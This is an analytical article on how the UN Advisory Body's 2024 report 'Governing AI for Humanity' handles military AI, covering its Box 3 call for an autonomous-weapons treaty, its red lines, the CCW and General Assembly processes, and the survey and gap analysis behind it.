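# Military AI in the UN Advisory Body's report "Governing AI for Humanity"

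## The Advisory Body and the UN forums for military AI

*Governing AI for Humanity* is a report on the international governance of artificial intelligence by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts. The Advisory Body released it on 19 September 2024, three days before world leaders met in New York for the UN's Summit of the Future. None of the report's seven recommendations deals with weapons. Most of its discussion of military AI is in a text box, Box 3, where the Advisory Body urges a treaty on autonomous weapons. States had by then discussed whether to have such a treaty for more than ten years, first in Geneva and later in New York as well.

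An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. UN documents use the longer phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems". AI in the military domain is a much wider subject that also includes AI for intelligence, planning, logistics, command and advice on targets. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), write that diplomats concentrated on autonomous weapons for a decade and broadened the conversation only in 2023. Software that proposes targets to an officer, who then orders the strike, is military AI but not an autonomous weapon, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it.

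### The Advisory Body

The idea of an advisory body on AI goes back to Secretary-General António Guterres's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He announced the members on 26 October 2023 and convened them for twelve months. He chose them from over 2,000 nominations, and they came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations page *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They included executives of Sony, OpenAI and Microsoft, as Reuters reported in *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023). The United Nations list *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) also includes a minister of the United Arab Emirates and the director of an AI centre at a Moscow university. All members served in a personal capacity, so the agreement of the minister or the director did not commit the Emirati or Russian government.

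Under its one-page terms of reference, printed as Annex B of its final report, the Advisory Body was to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations. A first report with options was due by the end of 2023 and a second by 31 August 2024. In the second report, the members could discuss the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency for AI. They had a small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, which donors funded outside the regular UN budget.

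The Advisory Body's terms of reference neither exclude nor mention military AI. They require the body to avoid duplicating existing forums and processes on AI, to make use of those forums instead, and to fully respect current UN structures and national, regional and industry prerogatives. Two UN forums were already dealing with autonomous weapons, so members had a reason to be cautious on that subject. The rule against duplication did not prohibit them from addressing it, however, since experts can urge negotiators on without duplicating the negotiation. The terms alone do not show whether this rule is why no recommendation deals with weapons.

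The Advisory Body made seven recommendations, which the UN summarised in its press release *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024): an international scientific panel on AI, a policy dialogue on AI governance, an AI standards exchange, a capacity development network, a global fund for AI, a global AI data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It also discussed an international agency but left it for later.

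The Advisory Body's members describe *Governing AI for Humanity* as a "majority consensus". They broadly agreed with it but did not have to endorse every point, so any given member may not support a particular sentence on weapons. The report does not bind any state. Governments did not negotiate it, and its proposals will have effect only if governments take them up in a forum where they make decisions.

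### The First Committee

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly is one UN forum for disarmament and international security. All 193 member states have a seat in it, according to UN News in *Disarmament for a peaceful world*. Its yearly session has three stages: a general debate, thematic discussions and action on drafts, according to the United Nations page *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*.

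In the last stage, the committee takes up draft resolutions that states have submitted. Delegations may explain how they intend to vote and ask for separate votes on single paragraphs. The committee then votes on the whole draft, or adopts it without a vote if nobody objects. The draft then goes to the plenary, where the same 193 states take the final decision (UN News, *The UN General Assembly's First Committee*). Most resolutions need a simple majority, but certain "important questions" need two thirds (United Nations, *Action Phase*).

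In a resolution, the General Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report, put a subject on next year's agenda and state what most governments think. But a resolution is not law, so it cannot oblige a state to give up a weapon.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The other forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), can make law. It is a framework treaty, opened for signature in 1981, to which the parties attach protocols on particular weapons. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Many states want a sixth on autonomous weapons.

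A protocol binds only the states that accept it. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, listed 128 parties to the convention in March 2025, but only between 96 and 121 for each protocol. Around a third of UN members are not parties to the convention, including Indonesia, Iran, Kenya and Thailand, as well as Egypt and Nigeria, which signed but never joined. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are parties, and defenders of the CCW regularly point out that the states with the most advanced capabilities take part in its talks.

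The parties began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, and a Group of Governmental Experts has led the work since 2017. Despite its name, the group is a meeting of government delegations. It is open to every party, and other states and civil society groups attend as observers. It decides by consensus, which in practice means that nobody objects. In *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*, Acheson (2022) calls this a veto for every state. Acheson was writing for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons.

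Russia used it in March 2022, when the Group was due to meet in Geneva for five days, a few weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. As Boulanin recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, an earlier SIPRI yearbook chapter, the Russian delegation asked for a postponement, arguing in part that sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow. Two days in, delegates were still discussing whether and how they could meet. The Brazilian chair then turned the session into an informal meeting, to which the normal rules of procedure did not apply, so that states could at least discuss the proposals on the table. The remaining three days were not webcast. In July the Group met formally and adopted a report, but only after most of the substance had been removed from the chair's draft, which Russia, Cuba and to some extent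 India had criticised.

Russia objected again on 1 November 2023, when the First Committee considered a draft resolution on autonomous weapons. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the Russian delegate called the Group in Geneva the "only and best forum" for the subject, said that the sponsors meant to move the discussion to the UN, and argued that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) needed no updating for these weapons. Russia then voted against the draft and against four of its paragraphs, including the one that put the subject on the following year's agenda. The committee kept all four paragraphs, none with more than five votes against, and adopted the draft resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

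One determined objector can hold up the CCW, which works by consensus, but not the First Committee. Russia lost little in New York, though, because the 164 states in the majority asked only for a report and an agenda item, not a treaty. The United States voted yes while telling the committee that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument and that it opposed any process parallel to the Group. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, the Arms Control Association's account of the CCW's December 2021 Review Conference, lists the United States with Russia among the states that had used consensus to hold off binding limits.

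### Where the forums stood in September 2024

The Group's main agreed text was still the 11 guiding principles it had adopted by consensus in 2019. The first is that international humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones. Another central point is human responsibility for the use of such weapons. The principles are little more than a common starting point. They are not a treaty, and states that accept them still disagree about whether the existing law is enough.

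In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the Group a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" and report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. The wording is a compromise that allows for either a protocol or a political declaration, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could both agree to the work.

The Group (GGE on LAWS) met in the last week of August 2024, three weeks before the Advisory Body published its report. The *Chair's summary* (2024) describes talks among 75 parties over a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. Under the draft's two-tier approach, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, such as those whose effects a user cannot anticipate and control. They would regulate the rest, for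 instance by limiting the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of engagements.

The approach itself had broad support. The trouble lay in the wording, and some of the disputed words would decide what a treaty covers:

- Some delegations wanted to keep "lethal" in the definition so that defensive systems would stay outside any prohibition. Others wanted it out, because humanitarian law also protects people from injury and because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon.
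- The chair's first draft also covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation. Without that phrase, some delegations feared, a token human action could take a weapon out of the rules. The phrase was missing from the version he circulated at the end of the session.
- Many delegations asked for "human control" where the draft had only "control".

All of this was provisional, on the chair's understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was.

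The General Assembly in New York had adopted the contested draft on 22 December 2023 as resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2024) calls it the Assembly's first resolution on the subject. The UN General Assembly's voting record for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) shows a plenary vote of 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Despite Russia's complaints, the Assembly left the subject in Geneva, stressing an urgent need to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, "in particular through" the Group. It did not call for a treaty. Its one practical request was for the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others and report back.

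Guterres did so in the United Nations report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88), published in August 2024. The longer of its two parts summarises what states had written to him. They had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and several thought they could start negotiating without one. Many favoured the two-tier approach. Some wanted a legally binding instrument, while others considered existing law sufficient or wanted a shared reading of it first. They were also divided over where to hold talks. Several feared that talks outside the Group would fragment the work, and several saw an advantage in a forum open to every state.

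The other part gives Guterres's own conclusions, which go well beyond the summary. He calls machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and wants international law to ban them. He repeats an earlier call for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate "without human control or oversight and that cannot be used" lawfully under humanitarian law, and regulate all others. Read literally, the "and" would limit the prohibition to weapons that meet both conditions. Palayer and Bruun treat the conditions as separate grounds for prohibition and add a third, the targeting of humans, which Guterres calls a moral line. He asks the CCW's parties to finish their mandate as soon as possible and encourages the Assembly to keep considering the matter, without choosing between the two forums.

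His phrase "widespread recognition" may overstate how far states agree. Some 73 states contributed, well under half the UN's membership, and they were presumably the more interested ones. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which found 47 states in favour of some form of prohibition or regulation. The same group listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opposed to a treaty or undecided. Their acceptance would matter a great deal, and any one of them could block a protocol under the CCW's consensus rule.

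No UN forum had a comparable mandate for military AI as a whole. The main international discussion took place outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which are limited to voluntary measures. The second summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024 and ended with a "blueprint for action". Klare and Liang count 61 countries that endorsed it, while Palayer and Bruun count 63. China attended but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia. Guterres recorded views from states that such initiatives belonged under the UN, where everyone could take part, and that they should not undermine the Group in Geneva.

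## What the report says about military AI

Box 3, "AI and national and international security", takes up most of a page in the United Nations report's chapter on risks. The Advisory Body starts by saying that many AI technologies are "inherently 're-purposable'", meaning that people can put a system built for one purpose to another use. It briefly raises concerns about surveillance, due process and accountability for human rights in policing and border control, and the rest of the box is about war.

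The Advisory Body lists five dangers of military AI: new arms races, a lower threshold for conflict, a blurred line between war and peace, the spread of the technology to non-state actors, and departures from long-standing principles of humanitarian law. These principles include distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians relative to the military gain.

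### The requests in Box 3

Most of the box consists of requests, nearly all of them to states. Only some would need new international law.

| Request | New or existing law |
|---|---|
| No automated "kill decisions" | New law, if the rule covers every weapon |
| No military use of AI that breaks international law | Existing law |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 | New law |
| Red lines for unlawful uses | Unclear from the wording |
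| Legal reviews of weapons by states | Existing law for parties to Additional Protocol I |
| Legal and technical reviews by manufacturers | Contracts or national rules |
| Shared methods of testing | Voluntary cooperation |
| Controls against non-state actors | National controls |
| Independent advisory boards | Optional national practice |

The request that states comply with international law adds the least, because they already have that duty. A public promise to comply would not change what they may lawfully do.

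The Advisory Body rejects automated kill decisions "on legal and moral grounds". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people affected by war, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that humanitarian law does not explicitly mention autonomous weapons, though its general rules already prohibit some types. A rule against all automated killing would therefore go beyond existing law.

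The report's clearest request for new law is the treaty. In October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, issued the *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, which asks states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument and to finish by 2026. The Advisory Body urges states "to follow up on this call".

The report adds that 120 member states (62 per cent of the UN's membership) support a new treaty. The Advisory Body cites no source for the figure and does not explain what counted as support, so the figure is hard to check. It cannot simply come from the First Committee's vote of November 2023, which was not about a treaty.

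Many states already have a duty to review weapons, and the Advisory Body builds on it. A review determines whether international law would prohibit the use of a weapon in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, describes reviews as a "clear procedural obligation" for parties to Additional Protocol I and a crucial step for every other state. The Advisory Body wants states to use contracts and other means to make manufacturers carry out reviews too, and to prevent "unethical design" through these reviews. A defence ministry could include this requirement in its next purchase contract without waiting for a treaty, but it would first have to decide what counts as unethical.

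The Advisory Body writes that states should also review "the use of AI", not only weapons. Such a review would cover software that proposes targets to an officer, which the ICRC excludes from its definition of autonomous weapons.

The Advisory Body also asks states to develop a common understanding of how to test and validate military AI, and to control it from design to decommissioning so that criminal and terrorist groups cannot get hold of it. It says advisory boards "could" provide independent scrutiny, but does not say who would appoint them or whether they would see secret material. The ICRC would go further on non-state groups, as its proposed treaty would also bind armed groups fighting in a civil war on the territory of a state that is party to the treaty.

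### The red line and the two-part approach

The Advisory Body considers it essential to identify red lines for unlawful uses, including "relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously". Autonomous weapons are defined by their ability to do this, so the phrase, read literally, covers every autonomous weapon that runs on AI, regardless of its target.

Guterres and Spoljaric asked for less. In the ICRC's text of their joint call, they want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and they describe the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that we must not cross". They would allow other autonomous weapons but restrict where, when and for how long these weapons operate, what they strike and how much force they use. A human would have to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to switch them off in time.

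The ICRC (2021) had already recommended this combination of two bans and a set of limits. Its 2024 submission turns the idea into possible treaty terms:

- **Unpredictable weapons:** a user must be able to understand, predict and explain what will trigger the weapon, and to predict and limit its effects. States could not develop, keep, transfer or use a weapon that fails either test.
- **Weapons against people:** the same ban would apply to a weapon that the presence of a person triggers, or whose "target profile" represents people. A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings, such as a shape or a heat signature, that the weapon treats as a target.
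- **All other autonomous weapons:** states would restrict them to objects that are military by nature, and limit the place, time and number of engagements.

The ban on unpredictable weapons largely spells out existing law, because a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective is already unlawful. For the ban on targeting people, the ICRC relies more on ethics, arguing that killing by machine process undermines human dignity. It also raises the practical problem that a soldier who was a lawful target when the weapon took off may have surrendered or been wounded by the time it strikes.

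The ICRC does not think that existing law bans autonomous weapons altogether. It writes that users must control a weapon's effects, but that this does not always require direct control over the weapon itself. If the Advisory Body meant its red line to describe current law, the ICRC disagrees. If the Advisory Body meant to propose a rule for a future treaty, that rule goes further than the joint call the Body endorsed one paragraph earlier.

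The sentence may have a narrower meaning. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Interim Report* (December 2023) drew a red line at "autonomous targeting and harming of human beings by machines". The members may have meant the same in 2024 and worded it loosely. But the 2024 sentence omits the reference to human beings, and *Governing AI for Humanity* does not explain why.

### Two weapons under each reading

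A warship's close-in weapon system shoots down incoming missiles. Once a sailor switches it to automatic mode, it fires when its sensors detect an object that matches the profile of a threat, and nobody chooses the individual target. The ICRC counts such systems as autonomous weapons and notes that a human supervisor can cancel or suspend the attack.

Read literally, the red line makes this system unlawful if it relies on AI, but it is not always obvious whether a system does. The United Nations report uses the OECD's definition, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions. This definition covers a trained image classifier but might not cover fixed rules written by an engineer. The red line could then permit an old ship's gun and prohibit its replacement, even though both fire without human approval. The ICRC avoids this problem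 by defining autonomous weapons by what the human does, whether or not the weapons use AI.

Under the two-part approach, the ship could keep its defence system if the crew supervised it, limited its time in automatic mode and kept it from firing where there are civilian ships or aircraft. The system aims at missiles, which are military by nature, and the crew presumably knows what will set it off.

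One passage of the joint call makes this less certain. Guterres and Spoljaric give weapons controlled by machine-learning algorithms as an example of unpredictability and call the idea "unacceptably dangerous". On that view, the ban might also cover a ship's defence system that uses trained software. The test in the ICRC's submission is more exact. The ICRC is especially concerned about software that can change after an attack begins, so a model fixed beforehand might pass, provided that users could still predict and explain what would trigger it.

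A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an operator launches one over a front line, its software looks for people carrying rifles, and nobody confirms the strike. Box 3 rules this weapon out under both the red line and the sentence on kill decisions. The ICRC's proposal would also ban it, because the munition's target profile represents people. The weapon would still be ruled out even if the operator showed that it was predictable, or that everyone in the area was a soldier at launch.

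Guterres's own report of August 2024 is less clear on this case, because the "and" in his treaty formula is ambiguous and might exempt a weapon that has some lawful use. A state could claim that its munition has such a use, for instance against a trench with no civilians nearby.

If an operator chose each person to strike, the munition would no longer be autonomous, and neither reading would prohibit it. The ICRC disregards human input that does not materially affect how the weapon selects or engages targets, so it would still consider the munition autonomous if the operator's click were only a formality.

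A munition that seeks out tanks is harder to classify. The ICRC would restrict it but not ban it, because its target profile represents a vehicle. But the tank has a crew, so letting a machine select and destroy it seems to automate the kind of kill decision that the Advisory Body rejects.

States would also have to give up different things under the two approaches. The ICRC noted in 2021 that ships and military bases already use automatic defences against missiles. At the time, it knew of no autonomous weapon in use against people except landmines. By August 2026, in a renewed appeal published by the ICRC, Guterres and Spoljaric described the world as "dangerously close" to autonomous targeting of humans. Fortune (2026) reported that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed the use of such weapons on the battlefield, and that the appeal still did not call for a blanket ban.

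Read literally, the red line would thus take working defences away from navies, which makes it much harder for their governments to accept. This is a serious weakness by the Advisory Body's own standard, because its report says in a footnote that red lines for AI will be enforceable only with global support and monitoring.

### The civilian limit

In paragraph lxi of the executive summary, the Advisory Body writes of its proposed AI office: "The focus should be on civilian applications of AI." Paragraph 186 of the main text gives nearly the same advice on working quickly, involving others and using existing UN resources, but does not include this sentence. The recommendation does not include it either. Under the recommendation, the office would advise the Secretary-General on "matters related to AI".

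The Advisory Body does not explain the difference. The limit appears in a single sentence of a summary and applies to one of seven proposals, and the word "focus" is weaker than "only". Still, officials who set up the office going by the summary could reasonably leave military AI out.

The interim report contains no such limit. In it, the UN AI Advisory Body warned that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain and could power lethal autonomous weapons. It wanted a global capability to monitor and respond to such threats, and thought the UN had "unique legitimacy to elaborate norms" in fields such as international security. On a weapons treaty, it noted only that states were considering autonomous weapons in the CCW. During its consultations, it asked how risk assessments should relate to these weapons.

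Between December 2023 and September 2024, the Advisory Body became more specific about weapons but proposed a more modest role for the UN Secretariat in dealing with them. Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that had supported the members' work, thought the final report as a whole had also become less ambitious. GPD's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) compares the report to a "plug-in" for the existing system.

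One good reason for an AI office to keep away from weapons is the rule against duplicating existing forums, here the General Assembly and the CCW. In their 2026 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric credited both forums with important groundwork and, rather than asking for a new body, called the CCW's Review Conference "the clearest path available" to treaty negotiations (ICRC).

An office would also need the consent of governments. The Advisory Body calls global governance of all aspects of AI "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests diverge, and it found little interest among them in an expensive new organisation. Both remarks are about AI in general, but governments are likely to be at least as protective of their weapons programmes. GPD does not discuss military AI, but its general warning applies here. It says the UN should first consider which functions it is best placed to perform,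 or it risks another initiative with too little support to matter.

The main argument against the limit is that if AI is "re-purposable", as the Advisory Body says, an office cannot reliably tell which systems will stay civilian. The Advisory Body writes in paragraph 203 that civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones in aviation and shipping, but that "this is not the case with general-purpose AI". According to the ICRC, even one kind of weapon can become another with little change. Many remote-controlled systems can already identify and track targets, so "a software upgrade or even just a change of doctrine" could let them fire autonomously.

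The office's other tasks would involve military AI anyway. It would support the proposed policy dialogue, and a footnote suggests that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs could contribute to that dialogue "on regulating AI in military systems". It would also help the UN to "speak with one voice" on AI, which is difficult to do while ignoring one of the technology's most contested uses.

The argument from existing forums is convincing for autonomous weapons but weaker for intelligence analysis, targeting advice and other military AI. No body like the Group in Geneva covered those subjects, so an office that followed them would have duplicated very little work.

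### A possible AI agency

The Advisory Body did not apply the civilian limit to the international AI agency it left for later. According to paragraph 209, such an agency could monitor AI systems that might threaten international peace and security or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law. It could also investigate incidents and verify that states meet their international obligations. An agency restricted to civilian AI could hardly do this work. Two of the models the Advisory Body names for it, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, exist largely to check that states do not build forbidden weapons.

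The Advisory Body suggests several developments that might justify starting to set up an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, deployed systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". None of these is specifically military, although the second would include an autonomous weapon of unknown origin.

The Advisory Body expects AI weapons to be cheaper to build and easier to hide than nuclear weapons, which would make verification difficult. It proposes that the scientific panel first commission research on when an agency might become necessary. Member states would decide whether to begin formal talks.

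## The survey, consultations and gap analysis behind the report

The Advisory Body gathered evidence for the report as a whole by surveying experts, holding consultations and mapping existing initiatives on AI governance. Military AI comes up in all three, but the Advisory Body cites no studies in Box 3.

### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

In May 2024, at the Advisory Body's request, the office of the UN technology envoy ran the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, a survey that asked experts how worried they were about AI. According to Annex E of the report, 348 people from 68 countries replied between 13 and 25 May. The office had drawn up the invitation list from its own contacts and the Advisory Body's. During the survey, it used regional networks and referrals from early respondents to add more names, especially from regions with little voice in discussions of AI.

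The survey listed 14 areas of harm. For each, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they were that harms would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. The intentional use of AI in armed conflict by states, with autonomous weapons as the example, had the second-highest share of worried respondents.

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
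| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| State use that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, excluding weapons | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

Only six points separate the top four, so their exact order means little. The gap between armed conflict and the two kinds of unintended harm is much larger.

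Concern about armed conflict varied by region. The average was 4.45 among the 67 African respondents and 4.43 among the 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and both groups rated it above every other area. It was 4.03 among the 175 respondents from the Western European and Others Group, a UN grouping that includes the United States, Canada, Australia and Israel. The 63 Asia-Pacific respondents averaged 3.93. The 13 Eastern European respondents averaged 3.69, but that sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the region.

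Annex E also compares the Western group with everyone else. Average concern about armed conflict was 4.03 in the Western group and 4.20 among the others. Asia-Pacific respondents were slightly less worried than Western ones, so the difference is not a simple divide between the West and the rest of the world.

The Advisory Body calls its sample "strong" and "balanced", though half the respondents were from the Western group and a fifth were American. This imbalance makes almost no difference to this result. If each of the five regions counted equally, the average would still be about 4.1.

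The bigger problem is how people got into the sample, since in every region, experts who know a UN body on AI governance may well worry more about AI than other experts do. Annex E does not say how many people the office invited, so readers cannot work out the response rate. For a similar survey on the benefits of AI that August, the office invited over 1,000 people and about 120 replied.

It is also unclear how much the respondents knew about weapons. About three quarters reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI and technology, but the annex has no category for military experience or humanitarian law.

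The question was broad, so a respondent could have been thinking of autonomous weapons, software that proposes targets, or both. Accidents, such as an autonomous weapon malfunctioning and hitting an ambulance, have no obvious place in the list, because the armed-conflict item was about intentional use and the item on unintended actions excluded autonomous weapons.

Respondents also did not estimate how likely any harm was. Someone can be very concerned about an improbable but terrible event, so events in the 18 months to November 2025 could not prove the respondents right or wrong.

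The survey shows that many people in the UN's AI networks, in several regions, considered military AI one of their main concerns. That was a good reason to discuss it in the report. The survey's findings are not evidence for a treaty, a 2026 deadline or any particular red line, since none of the rated questions were about remedies.

### The peace and security sessions

The Advisory Body also held "deep dives", which were expert discussions of single subjects, with more than 500 participants in total. The number of deep dives is uncertain. The report's main text gives 18, Annex D lists 19, and draft UN slides give 16 in one place and 18 in another. The Advisory Body also received over 250 written submissions and consulted governments, UN bodies and others at more than 40 events.

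Peace and security had three sessions, on 12 April, 29 April and 20 May 2024, more than any other subject. Agriculture and standards had two each, and the other twelve subjects had one each.

The report discloses very little about these sessions. Annex D gives their dates but no participants, agenda or minutes. The box on children summarises measures discussed in the deep dives, and the box on AI's effects on society summarises concerns and proposals discussed there, but Box 3 does not mention the sessions. The main text lists peace and security once among the subjects of consultation, in a paragraph concluding that AI could speed up sustainable development.

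The sessions may have influenced Box 3. They took place between the interim report, which did not ask for a treaty, and the final report, which did. But Guterres and the ICRC's president had already jointly called for one in October 2023, and members could have taken the idea from them. The report does not show whether the experts urged the Advisory Body to support a treaty, advised against it or discussed something else.

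The events listed in Annex C include one at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations and a visit to China by the technology envoy's office, but the annex does not state whether participants discussed weapons at either. None of the listed events is named after a disarmament forum or a defence ministry.

The office invited deep-dive participants to take the Pulse Check, so the 348 respondents may include people from the first two peace and security sessions. The survey and the consultations therefore cannot count as independent evidence of concern about military AI.

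### Representation and the count of 118 countries

The Advisory Body identifies three gaps in international AI governance. Many countries have no part in the main initiatives (representation), the initiatives do not fit together (coordination), and commitments do not lead to results (implementation).

Its best-known evidence for the representation gap is a count of countries in seven initiatives outside the UN:

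- the OECD and G20 principles on AI, both from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits on AI safety

Seven countries are party to all seven initiatives in the gap analysis, and 118 are party to none. The 118 include 48 of the 54 African states but none of the 29 in the Western group. None of the initiatives is military, so the count doesn't measure participation in discussions of military AI.

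Two sets of texts on military AI are useful for comparison. The first is the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which contains ten measures that states can endorse. It is not a binding treaty, as the American think tank CNAS points out in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). The second set comes from the REAIM summits. The most recent of these texts is the *Pathways to Action* of February 2026, which 45 states have endorsed, according to *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Foreign Ministry.

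The Advisory Body does not name the 118 countries. Most can be identified from the membership of the seven initiatives, however, and a list made this way matches the report's regional totals. On that basis, the military texts would change the count as follows:

| Text added to the seven | States it would remove from the 118 | Countries left |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Bahrain, Dominican Republic, Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Morocco | 112 at most |
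| 2026 REAIM text | Ecuador, Ghana, Morocco, Pakistan, Panama | 113 |
| Both | The ten states above | 108 at most |

The figures for the declaration are upper limits because its list of endorsers kept growing. The declaration had 54 endorsers by March 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump in *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and some of the later ones may also be among the 118.

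The Advisory Body's point still holds when military texts are counted, because they bring in only a few more countries. Each military text on its own leaves out more than 118 countries. Of the UN's 193 members, 148 are missing from the Spanish list, and at least 130 did not endorse the REAIM text of September 2024.

One weakness of this method is that it doesn't distinguish governments that attended and refused to sign from those that were never invited, because the Advisory Body counts a country as party to an initiative based on whether it endorsed the relevant text. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 REAIM summit signed at the time. At least some of the other 50 chose not to sign.

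A simple count also gives every country the same weight. The United States is party to all seven civilian initiatives and endorsed the 2024 REAIM text, and China signed the Bletchley declaration. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) notes that neither country endorsed the 2026 REAIM text. For military AI, their absence probably matters more than the difference between 108 and 118.

For autonomous weapons, the representation gap is smaller than the count suggests, because both UN forums are open to every state, although some may attend the Geneva forum only as observers. The gap was much wider for the rest of military AI, which had no such forum at the time.

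### Coordination and implementation

Military AI has a clear coordination gap. The *Blueprint for Action* (REAIM, 2024) lists the forums and initiatives then dealing with the subject: the REAIM summits and their regional events, a REAIM commission, the Political Declaration, the Group in Geneva, the UN Disarmament Commission and the Conference on Disarmament. It calls for them to be "synergistic and complementary" but makes nobody responsible for achieving this. The proposed AI office could do some of this coordination within the UN, but a civilian focus would make it less effective in that role.

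Some of the overlap is deliberate, because states that want a treaty can turn to a second forum if another state vetoes it in the first. Closer coordination could save diplomats time, but it could also let a state block talks in one place instead of several.

On implementation, the Advisory Body mainly discusses computing infrastructure, skills and money for countries that lack them. It suggests that peer pressure and learning from one another can make governments more accountable, and that civil society and scientists can help. These methods depend on outsiders knowing what a government does, which is often impossible for weapons. Dawn reports that in the 2026 REAIM text, states encourage one another to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security".

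A fund for computing power would do little to help a defence ministry review an AI weapon before using it, because the ministry needs lawyers, engineers and test data. The Political Declaration has gone a little further than a list of principles, since its endorsers planned three working groups at their first meeting in March 2024, but any such work still depends on states volunteering.

GPD criticises the report's overall approach of filling gaps in the existing patchwork of AI governance. It argues that this cannot provide the substance and procedures needed for good results, and that the Advisory Body should have put more emphasis on agreeing common norms. The criticism applies well to autonomous weapons, where the main obstacle was disagreement over new law rather than the lack of a forum.

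### How the mapping treats disarmament

The Advisory Body also maps documents from within the UN system. Figure 9 of its report shows 27 instruments that may apply to AI and 29 documents specifically about AI. The three items listed under "Peace and Security" are Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (which requires weapons reviews), the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the figure omits the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

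The Advisory Body may not have chosen to make the omission. It took the figure from a February 2024 UN white paper, based on a survey of UN entities, and labelled it "not exhaustive". The Office for Disarmament Affairs was among the 44 entities that answered. The figure has at least one other fault. It does not mark the Chemical Weapons Convention as binding, although the convention is, and the Advisory Body's total of 23 binding instruments leaves it out.

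The CCW appears in footnote 27, in a long list of international law that could guide a policy dialogue on AI, and the footnote also mentions the 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The Advisory Body therefore knew of this work but did not include it in its map of what the UN was doing.

Footnote 12 similarly omits General Assembly resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons. The footnote supports the claim that only "a couple of initiatives" from the UN are truly global in reach. It names a UNESCO recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI, which other footnotes identify as the 2024 resolutions on sustainable development and capacity-building. The Advisory Body treats autonomous weapons as an AI issue in Box 3, which weakens the possible defence that resolution 78/241 is about weapons, not AI in general.

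In footnote 13, the Advisory Body lists the use of AI in armed conflict among subjects that matter to certain regions but receive little attention in major initiatives. It attributes the neglect to those regions' under-representation and cites the Pulse Check. The Pulse Check's African and Latin American results support the claim that the subject matters to certain regions, but its Asia-Pacific results do not.

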